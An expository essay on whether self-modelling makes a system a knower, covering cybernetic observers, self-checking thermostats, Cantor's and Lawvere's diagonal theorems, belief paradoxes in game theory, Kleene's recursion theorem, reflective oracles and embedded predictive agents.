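# Self-Referential Classification and Epistemic Agency: Does Modelling Oneself Make a System a Knower?

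## Classifiers, transducers and self-models

Self-referential classification occurs when a system that sorts its inputs also sorts its own acts of sorting. A smoke alarm only sorts air into smoky and clear, while a person who thinks "I may have misread that label" is sorting one of her own readings. An epistemic agent is a system that forms and revises beliefs and deserves some credit when they turn out right. A newspaper contains information but is not an epistemic agent. The question is whether a system becomes a knower by modelling itself. Logicians, physicists, philosophers, psychologists and engineers have each worked on parts of this question, often using the same words with different meanings.

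### The observer in cybernetics

One modern form of the question comes from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines, organisms and societies. In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, Heinz von Foerster (1979) attacked a rule that he thought Western science took for granted: "The properties of the observer shall not enter the description of his observations." He replied that nobody could describe anything without having properties that make describing possible, so we should ask what those properties are. He saw that answering requires observing one's own observing, which invites the trouble logicians have with sentences such as "I am a liar", and he trusted newly developed calculi of recursion and self-reference to handle it. He called the study of observed systems first-order cybernetics and the study of observing systems second-order cybernetics. *Ethics and Second order Cybernetics*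 makes the same point about brains. It takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, so a complete theory has to account for its own writing, including who wrote it.

That demand applies to theories of observers. A complete theory of brains must cover the theorist's brain, but the argument doesn't require every brain, or every thermostat, to carry a theory of itself. It requires an observer to model itself only when the observer is part of what it models. The clearest case is modelling the whole universe. Ismael argues in *The Open Universe* that because we belong to the universe, nobody can model the whole of it without also modelling the modeller.

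### Observation spaces and classifiers

Stephen Wolfram's *Observer Theory* describes an observer as something that reduces a large set of possible inputs to a much smaller set of outputs. A piston that measures gas pressure fits this description. Many molecules push on it, but because it is rigid it moves as one body, so an immense number of molecular arrangements give the same reading. Wolfram lists "classifier" among the many names that different fields use for this kind of reduction. The reduction can go too far, since a device that gave the same output for every input would observe nothing useful.

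Buono (2026), in *Observers, Symmetries, and the Hierarchy of Language Classes*, makes the idea exact for strings of symbols. An observer is a function *O* from strings to a set *S*, the observation space, and a machine attached to the observer receives *O*(*x*) instead of *x*. If *O*(*x*) = *O*(*y*), the machine cannot treat *x* and *y* differently. One of Buono's observers only counts how many times each symbol occurs. It maps both 01 and 10 to "one 0, one 1", so no machine attached to it, however powerful, can pick out the strings that begin with 1. If an observer maps every string to the same value, even a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a general computer) attached to it can only accept every string or reject every string.

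A system's observation space is the set of all inputs it can receive and tell apart. A classifier is a rule that gives each of these inputs a verdict, such as yes or no. Each input can get either verdict regardless of the others, so there are 2ⁿ possible yes-or-no classifiers for *n* inputs, or eight for three inputs.

Buono also proves that an observer whose output is a function of another observer's output supports only verdicts that the other also supports, so further processing never adds a distinction. This applies to any system that classifies its own acts of classification. For example, a monitor that receives only the verdict "too cold" needs further input to tell a cold room from a broken sensor that always reads cold.

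### Transduction and representation

Transduction is the lawful conversion of one signal into another. For example, a thermometer turns heat into a reading, and the retina turns light into electrical signals. In Wolfram's account, transduction is often part of the coupling between observer and world, and it comes before the reduction of many inputs to few.

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be wrong about it. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, includes the possibility of error among the widely agreed constraints on any theory of the subject, and uses a toy theory to show why causation alone cannot account for it. In the toy theory, a state represents whatever causes it. If a red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb both cause the same state, that state must mean "red, or white under a red bulb". This is true in both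 cases, so the state can never be wrong. The most popular solution, teleosemantics, appeals to function. A state represents something because it stands between a mechanism that produces it and a mechanism that uses it, and error is possible because both mechanisms have functions they can fail to perform. Tree rings are not representations on this account because nothing in the tree uses them to tell its age, even though onlookers can.

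An ordinary thermostat arguably represents the temperature of a room rather than merely transducing it. The furnace uses the thermostat's state, and the thermostat was designed to track the room's temperature and can fail to do so. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and leave the bed too cold. If this is misrepresentation, a system can represent without any self-reference.

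It is harder to settle whether the thermostat represents anything in its own right. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, but stresses that this depends on an interpreter choosing where the system ends, what its goal is and how it is supposed to pursue that goal. Martínez raises a worry that applies here. If scientists choose the conditions under which a state counts as accurate, their theory describes what the state represents *for scientists*, when the aim was to learn what it represents for the system that contains it.

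### Three thermostats

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, describes a simple thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy ascribed just three beliefs to the thermostat (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and admitted that he did so "partly as a provocation". It has no beliefs about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs. Its observation space has three members, none of which concerns the thermostat itself.

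Suppose the thermostat also records each command it sends to the furnace and checks the record to avoid sending the same command twice in a row. This logging thermostat has its own outputs among its inputs. Each observation is now a pair, a temperature band and the last command ("on" or "off"), so there are six possible observations instead of three. The logging thermostat has a self-model in the minimal sense of a representation, inside a system, of that system's own body, states or behaviour.

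The sense is thin in two ways. First, a record of commands doesn't show what happened. McCarthy's house once became too hot upstairs because a valve stuck when a controller tried to shut off the hot water. A logging thermostat in that house would have had a perfect record of its commands but no information about the valve. Second, nothing in the log marks it as the thermostat's own. If the thermostat were connected to the log from the house next door, it would use that log in exactly the same way, with worse results. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) uses the term "self-indexing" for what is missing, which is a state that represents some process as belonging to the system itself.

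McCarthy noted that plumbers were getting more expensive and microcomputers cheaper, and imagined a control system that would know whether its actions had succeeded and know something of "its own state of health". A self-checking thermostat is a small version of this. It compares its log with the readings that follow. If it has called for heat for three hours and the reading has not changed, it tests the main sensor against a spare one in the hall. If the two disagree in the way a dead sensor would explain, it marks the main sensor as faulty and uses the spare. It needs the spare because a dead sensor and a stuck valve leave the same trace in the log, and by Buono's result, no analysis of that log could tell them apart.

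The thermostat's "sensor faulty" state evaluates another of its classifications, "too cold", and changes how the device responds to it. Self-monitoring is this kind of evaluation, in which a system assesses its own classifications, for example as likely right or wrong.

A sceptic can redescribe the whole arrangement as one larger classifier, which takes in the history of both sensors and all past commands and returns "on" or "off". This describes the behaviour correctly but leaves out how the parts divide the work. One internal state is supposed to track whether another is right, and it can fail at that while the other succeeds. Psychologists draw a similar division in people. The entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens's 1992 proposal, in which an object level remembers or perceives, and a meta level models it, collects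 feedback from it and sends it commands.

Metarepresentation means representing a representation *as* a representation, as in believing that one has a belief. Proust (2019) holds that this requires concepts, including a concept of oneself, while metacognition requires only the ability to monitor and control one's own cognitive activity. Other theorists, classed as monists in the encyclopedia, hold that uncertainty is metacognitive only if one explicitly judges that one is uncertain. The self-checking thermostat has no concept of itself or of a belief, so it meets at most Proust's standard for metacognition.

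Nothing verifies the check itself. Wolfram faces a similar regress when he asks how to establish that an observer has finished observing, since that also takes an observer. He ends it by making the mind that forms the final impression the arbiter. An engineer stops after one or two checks and accepts that the fault detector may itself be faulty.

### Four ways to include a classifier

An observation space that "includes the classifier" may include every possible classifier, the classifier in use, that classifier's outputs, or some measure of its reliability, and these options require vastly different resources.

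Even the plain thermostat cannot include every possible classifier. Its three observations allow eight yes-or-no classifiers, so it cannot have a separate observation for each. Enlarging the space to eight observations widens the gap, because eight observations allow 256 classifiers. The diagonal argument, a proof that builds an item missing from any proposed list, extends the result to infinite spaces.

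A single classifier, the one in use, raises no such counting problem. McCarthy's example is an operating system that computes a checksum of its own code every few minutes. This number should stay the same unless a fault has altered the code. McCarthy thought introspection was easier in principle for programs than for people, because a program's entire memory can be inspected. But a program that could predict its own action faster than it acts could then do something else, so he concluded only that self-simulation must be slow.

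Recording outputs is even easier, as the logging thermostat shows. The self-checking thermostat adds a check on reliability, which has surprisingly little to do with access to the rule. A checksum can establish that a program hasn't changed since yesterday, but it will still match if the program was already faulty. Conversely, the self-checking thermostat contains no description of its own rule but can still detect when its verdicts go wrong.

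### What a threshold might mark

If "its classifiers" means all possible classifiers, an observation space cannot include them. In the other three senses of the phrase, a plain thermostat works without them, so the open question is whether a system needs any of them to *know* something. A related question is whether self-representation adds a new kind of relation to the world to transduction, or only more inputs and fewer mistakes. If it does add something, is there a threshold at which a system changes in kind?

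McCarthy doubted that self-awareness was a single property that a thing either has or lacks. He sketched a series that starts with quantities a system can almost always observe or control, such as the positions of its joints. Next comes a term for itself as one object among others, then as an actor among actors, and finally as something that believes and wants. He preferred to ascribe mental qualities piecemeal, and treated the thermostat as a limiting case, comparing it to the number one and a stone to zero. Such a series can still contain a sharp step, but anyone who claims to have found one has to say what it is a step towards, because agency, knowledge and consciousness are different things.

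Agency concerns what a system does and whose goals it serves. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) gives a common characterisation of agency as the capacity to regulate internal states toward self-generated goals. None of the three thermostats meets this definition, because the householder sets the temperature, and better fault detection doesn't change that. Other definitions use different criteria. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) grades systems by memory and adaptivity, with a simple thermostat in the lowest class. On that scale, memory would count toward a system's grade even where the goal comes from outside.

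Whether a system knows something depends on whether it is right and whether it deserves credit for being right. The encyclopedia's entry describes cognitive actions as aimed at acquiring information, and metacognition as compensating for whatever would interfere with them. None of the three devices comes closer to being an epistemic agent than the self-checking thermostat, which compensates for interference with its readings. But a critic could fairly answer that the engineer who wrote the check deserves the credit.

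Consciousness may not depend on self-monitoring. Bennett's *No Selves, No Consciousness* ties human consciousness to a hierarchy of selves. But David Chalmers, in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, finds it plausible that a dog has visual experiences without being able to monitor them. He even thinks it just possible that there is something it is like to be a thermostat, including an ordinary one.

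## Why no observation space can contain every classifier of itself

The plain thermostat has three observations and eight possible yes-or-no classifiers, and enlarging its observation space widens the gap. If an engineer adds the eight classifiers as new observations, the resulting eleven observations allow 2¹¹, or 2,048, classifiers. No number of added observations is enough, because 2ⁿ is larger than *n* for every whole number *n*.

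Counting is less reliable for infinite spaces, because an infinite collection can be the same size as one that looks bigger. For example, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since doubling pairs each whole number with exactly one even number. The nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor found an argument that works for sets of any size.

### Cantor's theorem

Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, restates Cantor's theorem in terms of sets and functions. Let *T* be the observation space and *Y* the set of verdicts. To include classifiers in the space, we use each observation as the name of a classifier. Let *f*(*t*, *s*) be the verdict that the classifier named *s* gives on the observation *t*. An observation *s* represents a classifier *g* if *g*(*t*) = *f*(*t*, *s*) for every *t*.

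We also need an operation *α* that turns verdicts into verdicts, such as the flip that swaps yes and no. A fixed point of *α* is a verdict that *α* leaves unchanged, and the flip has none.

The theorem is that if *α* has no fixed point, then no observation represents the classifier *g*(*t*) = *α*(*f*(*t*, *t*)). The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that some observation *c* does represent *g*. Then *g*(*t*) = *f*(*t*, *c*) for every *t*.
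2. This must hold when *t* is *c* itself, so *g*(*c*) = *f*(*c*, *c*).
3. By the definition of *g*, *g*(*c*) = *α*(*f*(*c*, *c*)).
4. Therefore *f*(*c*, *c*) = *α*(*f*(*c*, *c*)), which makes *f*(*c*, *c*) a fixed point of *α*. There is no such fixed point, so no *c* represents *g*.

The thermostat gives a small example. Each of its three observations names one classifier, and each row below shows that classifier's verdicts.

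| Name | Classifier | too cold | OK | too hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "too cold" | Should the heating be on? | **yes** | no | no |
| "OK" | Is the room uncomfortable? | yes | **no** | yes |
| "too hot" | Is the room warm enough? | no | yes | **yes** |
| (none) | Is the room OK? | no | yes | no |

The bold entries on the diagonal (yes, no, yes) are the classifiers' verdicts on their own names. Flipping them produces the bottom row, which differs from the first row under "too cold", from the second under "OK" and from the third under "too hot". The missing classifier is an ordinary one that tests whether the room is OK.

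The engineer could add a fourth observation, "sensor unplugged", as the missing name. Every classifier must then classify this observation too, so "Is the room OK?" splits into two classifiers, one that answers no when the sensor is unplugged and one that answers yes. If the new name stands for the one that answers no, flipping the longer diagonal produces the one that answers yes. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2026) points out that a larger table cannot help, because the flipped diagonal also differs from each new row at that row's own diagonal entry.

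The engineer can still include any particular classifier by naming it, including the one the thermostat uses. Yanofsky draws the philosophical conclusion that a set of things cannot describe its own properties, and then, more carefully, that there must be some limitation in how the set deals with them. The proof supports only the more careful claim, because it shows that some classifier will always lack a name, but not that this classifier is one the engineer needs.

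Adding a third verdict, "unsure", doesn't avoid the problem. Let *α* turn yes into no, and turn both no and "unsure" into yes. This operation has no fixed point, so the proof still works. Yanofsky uses the same operation, with "meaningless" as the third value, against people who try to dissolve the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") by calling the sentence neither true nor false. Any set of two or more verdicts has an operation with no fixed point. Higuchi proves that if we allow all functions, a non-empty space can contain names for all its classifiers only when there is a single possible verdict, in which case the classifiers can't distinguish anything.

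### Russell's and Grelling's paradoxes

Bertrand Russell's paradox uses the same table, with sets in place of temperatures. Each set *t* represents the classifier "Is this a member of *t*?", and the flipped diagonal picks out the sets that are not members of themselves. If there were a set *R* of exactly those sets, *R* would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. By Cantor's theorem, no set represents this classifier, so there is no such *R*. A contradiction arises only if we assume that every condition defines a set. Ordinary set theory avoids it, as Higuchi explains, by letting a condition define a subset of a set we already have, but not a set of everything that satisfies it.

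Lawvere (2006), in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, remarks that many people found it hard to understand how Russell could rename Cantor's theorem a paradox. Yanofsky makes a similar point with the village barber who shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves. We readily accept that no such village exists, but people find it much more disturbing to learn that some collection is not a set.

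Grelling's paradox concerns adjectives. "Polysyllabic" has several syllables and so describes itself, but "monosyllabic" does not. Call an adjective heterological if it does not describe itself. Then "heterological" is heterological if and only if it is not. We can't reply, as we can to Russell's paradox, that the thing in question doesn't exist, because we have just defined the word. But we can give up the assumption that, for every adjective and every word, there is a definite answer to whether the adjective describes the word. Higuchi treats the example only as motivation for the formal question, since nobody has shown that every such case has a definite answer in English.

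### When every classifier has a name

Lawvere's 1969 paper proves a general form of the contrapositive of Cantor's theorem. If every classifier on a space has a name in that space, then every operation on verdicts has a fixed point. The proof uses the same steps as Cantor's. Take any operation *α* and form *g*(*t*) = *α*(*f*(*t*, *t*)). By assumption *g* has a name, *c*, so *g*'s verdict on its own name, *f*(*c*, *c*), equals *α*(*f*(*c*, *c*)) and is a fixed point of *α*.

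An observation space therefore cannot contain every yes-or-no classifier of itself, because swapping yes and no has no fixed point. One remedy is to allow other kinds of verdict. Random verdicts offer a way out, for example, because the swap leaves a probability of one half unchanged. Another remedy is to restrict which classifiers and operations are allowed.

Lawvere stated the theorem for categories, which are collections of objects and the permitted maps between them. There, "every classifier" means every *permitted* classifier, and the theorem can apply to cases with more than one verdict. Higuchi adds that the proof for a given *α* needs a name for only one classifier, the *g* that it constructs. Leaving *g* unnamed is enough to avoid a fixed point.

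### Restricting the permitted classifiers

A digital device can use only classifiers that some program computes. Every program is a finite text, so there are no more programs than whole numbers, and counting no longer rules out giving each computable classifier of whole numbers a whole number as its name. But Higuchi shows that no program can use such a naming scheme to return every classifier's verdicts. Suppose a program took any observation *n* and any name *m* and always returned the verdict of classifier *m* on *n*. A second program could run it on *n* and *n* and flip the answer. The second program would be a computable classifier that always gives a verdict, but it would have no name in the scheme because it would disagree with each classifier *n* on observation *n*.

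The result changes if we also allow programs that sometimes run forever. A universal interpreter can run every program on every input, including the program that flips the diagonal. Given its own name, this program runs forever because it needs its own answer before it can reverse it. Running forever differs from answering "unsure", because a program can receive "unsure" and reverse it, but cannot tell that an answer will never come. Higuchi uses another diagonal argument to prove that no program can reliably predict which programs will run forever, a problem known as Alan Turing's halting problem.

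Suppose verdicts are numbers from 0 to 1, and all classifiers and operations on verdicts must be continuous, meaning they have no sudden jumps. Every such operation then has a fixed point, a verdict it leaves unchanged. For instance, reversing a verdict turns *x* into 1 − *x*, which leaves one half unchanged. Lawvere's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a space that contains all its own continuous classifiers. However, *Brouwer fixed point theorem as a corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) gives a proof that no topological space maps continuously onto the space of all its continuous classifiers of this kind, provided those classifiers form a suitable space. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, had suggested the question as a problem in decision theory for AI systems. If the proof is right, having fixed points is necessary for full inclusion but not sufficient.

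*The Countable Reals* (2024) describes a restricted mathematical universe in which the whole numbers list every sequence of values between 0 and 1, and therefore every graded classifier of whole numbers. By Lawvere's theorem, every function from that interval to itself must then have a fixed point. In ordinary mathematics, the function that sends every value below one half to 1 and every other value to 0 has no fixed point, but that function does not exist in the restricted universe. The function that swaps yes and no, which also has no fixed point, does exist there, so even in that universe no list contains every yes-or-no classifier of whole numbers.

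Higuchi also gives an example of full inclusion that needs no unusual universe. The observations are sets of whole numbers, where each number can be thought of as a reported fact. A permitted rule turns one such set into another. Each item of output must depend on finitely many items of input, and adding input must never remove an output. Each such rule is equivalent to a list of instructions of the form "once the input contains these items, output that one". Higuchi numbers every possible instruction, so every permitted rule can be written as a set of whole numbers, which is also an observation. For example, instruction 14 is "always output 4", and instruction 98 is "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". The rule {14, 98} returns {4, 7} when applied to {1, 2}, and {4} when applied to itself.

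The drawback is that no permitted rule can respond to an absence. "Output 5 unless the input contains 3" breaks the second condition, because adding 3 to the input would remove 5 from the output. A self-checking thermostat that withdraws "too cold" when its spare sensor disagrees needs a rule of this kind. This matters for epistemic agency, which involves revising beliefs as well as forming them. A system confined to these rules could add a note that an earlier verdict was wrong, but it could not have a rule that acts on a verdict only while no such note has arrived.

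### Two observers who classify each other

The impossibility remains even if two systems divide the work so that neither classifies itself. Brandenburger and Keisler show this in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*. Their subject is game theory, where a player's best move can depend on what the other player believes.

In their model, Ann and Bob each have a set of possible states, and in each state a player considers certain states of the other possible. Ann *believes* a statement about Bob if it is true in every state of his that she considers possible. She *assumes* it if the states she considers possible are exactly the states in which it is true. An assumption is thus a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. The paradox is that Ann cannot believe that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

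We can see why by asking whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. She thinks Bob assumes that she does believe this. If she does, then in her view his assumption is right, which contradicts her believing that it is wrong. If she does not, then in her view his assumption is wrong, so she does believe that it is wrong after all. This informal argument relies on Ann knowing what she believes. The formal proof does not, because it uses only Ann's beliefs about Bob and Bob's beliefs about Ann.

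Brandenburger and Keisler call a model complete for a language if, whenever a statement in the language about one player is true in some state, some state of the other player assumes it. They prove that no model is complete for its own first-order language, which is built from the model's basic relations with "and", "not", "every" and similar words. Counting alone would not prove this, because such a language may contain only as many statements as there are whole numbers, and the players may have that many states. The statements that are true in some state but never assumed need not be obscure. In every model, at least one of them appears in a list of six that begins with a trivial truth and continues with "Bob rules out nothing".

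Two variations show what the result depends on. If players only have to *believe* every possible statement, suitable models are easy to build. We can give Ann one state for each of Bob's, in which she considers only that state possible. For any statement that is true in at least one of Bob's states, Ann then has a state in which she believes it, though she is implausibly certain in each one. Models are also easy to build if only Ann has to be able to assume everything about Bob, since we can give her a separate state for each non-empty set of his states. The impossibility arises when Bob must also be able to assume everything about Ann. An observer can therefore contain every classifier of something else, as long as that thing doesn't have to contain every classifier of the observer.

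Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, reduce the two-person argument to the one-person argument. They link one of Ann's states to another whenever Ann, in the first state, considers possible a state of Bob's in which he considers the second possible. This produces a table with Ann's states along both sides, and Lawvere's reasoning applies to it. The same construction extends the argument to any number of agents, where the first believes that the second believes, and so on, until the last assumes something about the first.

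Their analysis also explains why the paradox disappears in languages without "not". Every operation such a language can express preserves order, which guarantees a fixed point under mild conditions. Brandenburger and Keisler had already built complete models for a language of this kind. Abramsky and Zvesper construct others by limiting what the players can assume, for example to finite sets of states.

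### Is self-reference to blame?

Yanofsky shows that the proof doesn't depend on the table's diagonal, where each classifier is applied to its own name. A classifier is missing from the table if it differs from every row in at least one place, and it doesn't matter where. In the thermostat's table, take the verdict of the "OK" row on "too cold", of the "too hot" row on "OK", and of the "too cold" row on "too hot". These are yes, yes and no. Flipping them gives no for "too cold", no for "OK" and yes for "too hot". This is the classifier "Is the room too hot?", which is therefore also missing from the table.

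The names need not belong to the observation space. The argument would still work if they were cards in a drawer, as long as there were no more cards than observations. A drawer of cards doesn't model anything, so this limit cannot distinguish a transducer from a knower.

Yanofsky asks whether self-reference plays a role in these theorems, and whether the off-diagonal proof destroys Russell's vicious-circle principle (roughly, that we may not define a thing in terms of a collection to which it belongs). He leaves both questions open. Cantor's theorem does not seem to need self-reference in the sense of a classifier being applied to its own name. The paradoxes are a harder case. Suppose that "Is the room too hot?", defined by flipping entries as above, did have a row in the table. At some observation its definition would use the entry in that row, and its answer there would have to be the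 opposite of itself. The definition still relies on a table that is supposed to contain the thing defined, which is the kind of circle Russell objected to.

In 1993 the philosopher Stephen Yablo tried to construct a paradox without circularity. He imagined an infinite list of sentences, each of which reads "All later sentences are untrue". If the first sentence is true, every later sentence is untrue. But then the second sentence is true, because all the sentences after it are untrue, and this is a contradiction. If the first sentence is untrue, some later sentence is true, and the same reasoning applies to that one. Philosophers still disagree about whether Yablo's list is implicitly circular. Karimi (2018), in *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory*, builds a version of the Ann and Bob paradox on this pattern, using two infinite lists of players whose beliefs concern only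 players further down the lists. Karimi's formal treatment replaces these lists with Ann and Bob at successive moments, so that each belief concerns only what the two will later believe and assume.

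## How a system can include itself in what it observes

No observation space can contain every classifier of itself, but to predict its own behaviour, a system needs only the one it runs. It has to obtain a description of that classifier, which is easy, and then use the description without contradiction.

### A program that has its own source code

A complete self-description seems to need a description of the self-description, and so on without end. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that it does not. We can see how his construction works by following an instruction in English:

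> Take the following text, add a copy of it in quotation marks to the end, and count the words in the result: "Take the following text, add a copy of it in quotation marks to the end, and count the words in the result:"

The quoted text has 22 words. Adding a quoted copy gives a text of 44 words, which is the whole instruction, so anyone who follows the instruction counts the words in it. There is no regress because the quoted half describes the unquoted half, and copying reproduces the quoted half without further description.

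We could replace "count the words in" with anything else a program can do to a text, such as computing a checksum or looking for a faulty line. By Kleene's second recursion theorem, for anything a program can do with a text it receives, some program does the same with its own source code. McCarthy's self-checking operating system reads its code from memory, but Kleene's construction works even for a program that cannot inspect its memory.

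A program that has its own code may still be unable to predict its output. If it runs the code to find out, the copy also runs its own code, as does the copy's copy, and no output ever comes. Analysing the code instead of running it can avoid this loop, and a program can learn a good deal that way, including its own length and what it will do regardless of any prediction. But the diagonal argument rules out a method of analysis that predicts every program's output, since a program could apply the method to its own code and then do the opposite of what the method predicts.

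The same trouble affects two programs that have each other's code. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each can predict the other. If the first is going to choose heads, the second will choose tails, but the first will foresee this and choose tails too. Every pair of choices leads to a similar contradiction, so the two programs can't both predict correctly.

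Adding a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether an ordinary program will ever finish, doesn't help. A player with one could predict any ordinary program, but not, in general, an opponent that also has one.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues remove the contradiction by allowing some answers to be random. Their reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. The programs may also flip coins. Each question names a program *M* that outputs 0 or 1, together with a probability *p*, and asks whether *M* outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle obeys three rules:

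- If the probability is greater than *p*, it always answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, it always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

Let *M* be a program that queries the oracle about whether *M* will output 1 with a probability greater than one half. *M* outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, then *M* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

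1. If 1 − *q* is greater than one half, the oracle must always answer yes. Then *q* is 1, and *M* never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If 1 − *q* is less than one half, the oracle must always answer no. Then *q* is 0, and *M* always outputs 1, which is again a contradiction.
3. So 1 − *q* is exactly one half, and so is *q*. The third rule allows this.

Lawvere's theorem allows this escape by random verdicts because the operation that turns *p* into 1 − *p* has a fixed point at one half. The oracle's answers also depend on the threshold in the question. If *M* asked about a probability of 0.7, then by the same reasoning the oracle would answer yes 30 per cent of the time, and *M* would output 1 with a probability of exactly 0.7.

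*M* learns very little from this exchange. The oracle's answer is a coin toss, which *M* then reverses, so *M* could not have predicted its own output. The oracle lets a program have correct *probabilities* for its own behaviour, which is weaker than knowing what it will do.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can obey the three rules for all programs at once, which is not obvious. For suitable finite sets of questions, they give an elementary proof that turns the questions into a game. Each question has a main player, whose probability of choosing 1 stands for the oracle's probability of answering yes. The payoffs reward this player for obeying the oracle's rules. Other players supply independent copies of the main player's choice, and a third group plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the copying players to keep their probabilities equal to the main player's. Every finite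 game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, and the main players' equilibrium strategies give the oracle's answers. The contrary program *M* asks one question once, so its game needs three players.

An agent can use a reflective oracle to make decisions. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, scored as 1 and 0.75. The agent asks the oracle whether a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2, or 0.375, does so more than half the time. The oracle answers no, so the agent takes action 0. The method still works when the payoffs depend on other agents that decide in the same way. Such agents play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, this means each chooses heads half the time, with the randomness coming from the oracle. Classical game theory lists the players separately from the world they act in, but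 here they are part of a program that describes the world.

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approximate one. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) extend a 2016 conference paper and show that all their constructions with reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program can therefore produce a series of estimates that converge on the right value, although nobody can tell from the series how close the latest estimate is. Limit-computability is a weak guarantee for an agent that has to act by a deadline, but it shows that a machine can approximate consistent self-prediction.

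### Universes and environments

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns from experience. It considers every environment that a very broad class of programs can generate, gives simpler environments more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him. None of the environments AIXI considers contains an AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of them.

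Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, the rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible action. It updates its beliefs about its policy when it acts and about the environment when it observes, and neither set of beliefs affects the other.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) merge the two sets in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. In their terms, an *environment* gives probabilities for the next percept, given the history and the agent's latest action, and a *universe* also gives probabilities for the agent's actions. An environment could include "If the heating comes on at 17 degrees, the reading will probably rise." A universe would add "At 17 degrees, this thermostat will probably turn the heating on."

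An embedded Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to possible universes and updates them on everything it observes, including its own actions. Its actions can therefore change its beliefs about the rest of the world. For example, if it observes itself cooperating, it assigns a higher probability to universes in which similar agents cooperate.

If such an agent starts by giving the true universe some positive probability, however small, its predictions of its percepts and its own actions converge, with probability one, on the true probabilities. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced this *grain-of-truth* condition in 1993. The world doesn't have to be stable, so the agent can learn to predict other agents that are also learning.

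The condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, and what the agent does depends on its starting beliefs. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies that the other might use. Player 1's best strategy, given her list, may be missing from player 2's list. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs, so his best strategy may change to one that is missing from player 1's list. Adding that one may change player 1's best strategy again.

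This resembles the thermostat's table, where every new row left another classifier without a name. But the players' lists only have to contain the best strategies for players who hold beliefs about those same lists. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class that contains all computable strategies and a best strategy for every reasonable set of starting beliefs about the class. They also construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Catt and colleagues had assumed such an agent was possible but had not shown it.

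Meulemans and colleagues do the same for universes. They also propose a second kind of oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictive model instead of about arbitrary programs. This oracle handles non-terminating programs more naturally, but each program can consult it only a limited number of times per output, so an agent that relies on it can't plan over an unlimited future.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

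In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Meulemans and colleagues use, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so an agent that takes the other's choice as given will defect. But if the other player is an exact copy of the agent, both will make the same choice, so the agent will get 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

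The worked example is a repeated game in which each agent cares only about the current round. The agents are twins but do not know it. Each initially assigns probability *α* to the other following the same policy as itself, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same pool.

Let *P* be the probability an agent currently assigns to facing a twin. By the agent's estimate, the probability that the other player cooperates is higher by *P* if the agent cooperates than if it doesn't. The other player's cooperation adds 2 to the agent's payoff whatever the agent does, and the agent's own cooperation reduces that payoff by 1. So cooperating is better when 2*P* is greater than 1, or *P* is greater than one half.

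At first the agents may both defect. Each round in which they act alike is evidence that they are twins, because twins always match and independent players might not. Whether *P* ever reaches one half depends on *α* and on the share of the pool that would defect forever against a defector. If that share is 5 per cent, the agents eventually start cooperating, and continue to, when *α* is above about 4.8 per cent. With *α* at 4 per cent, *P* rises only to about 45 per cent and the agents defect forever.

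Much of this cooperation is due to the decision rule rather than to self-inclusion. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues are also parts of the world they model, yet they would defect. They follow causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its effects. Each agent imagines changing its own output while the other agents' choices stay the same. These agents play Nash equilibria, and the only Nash equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection.

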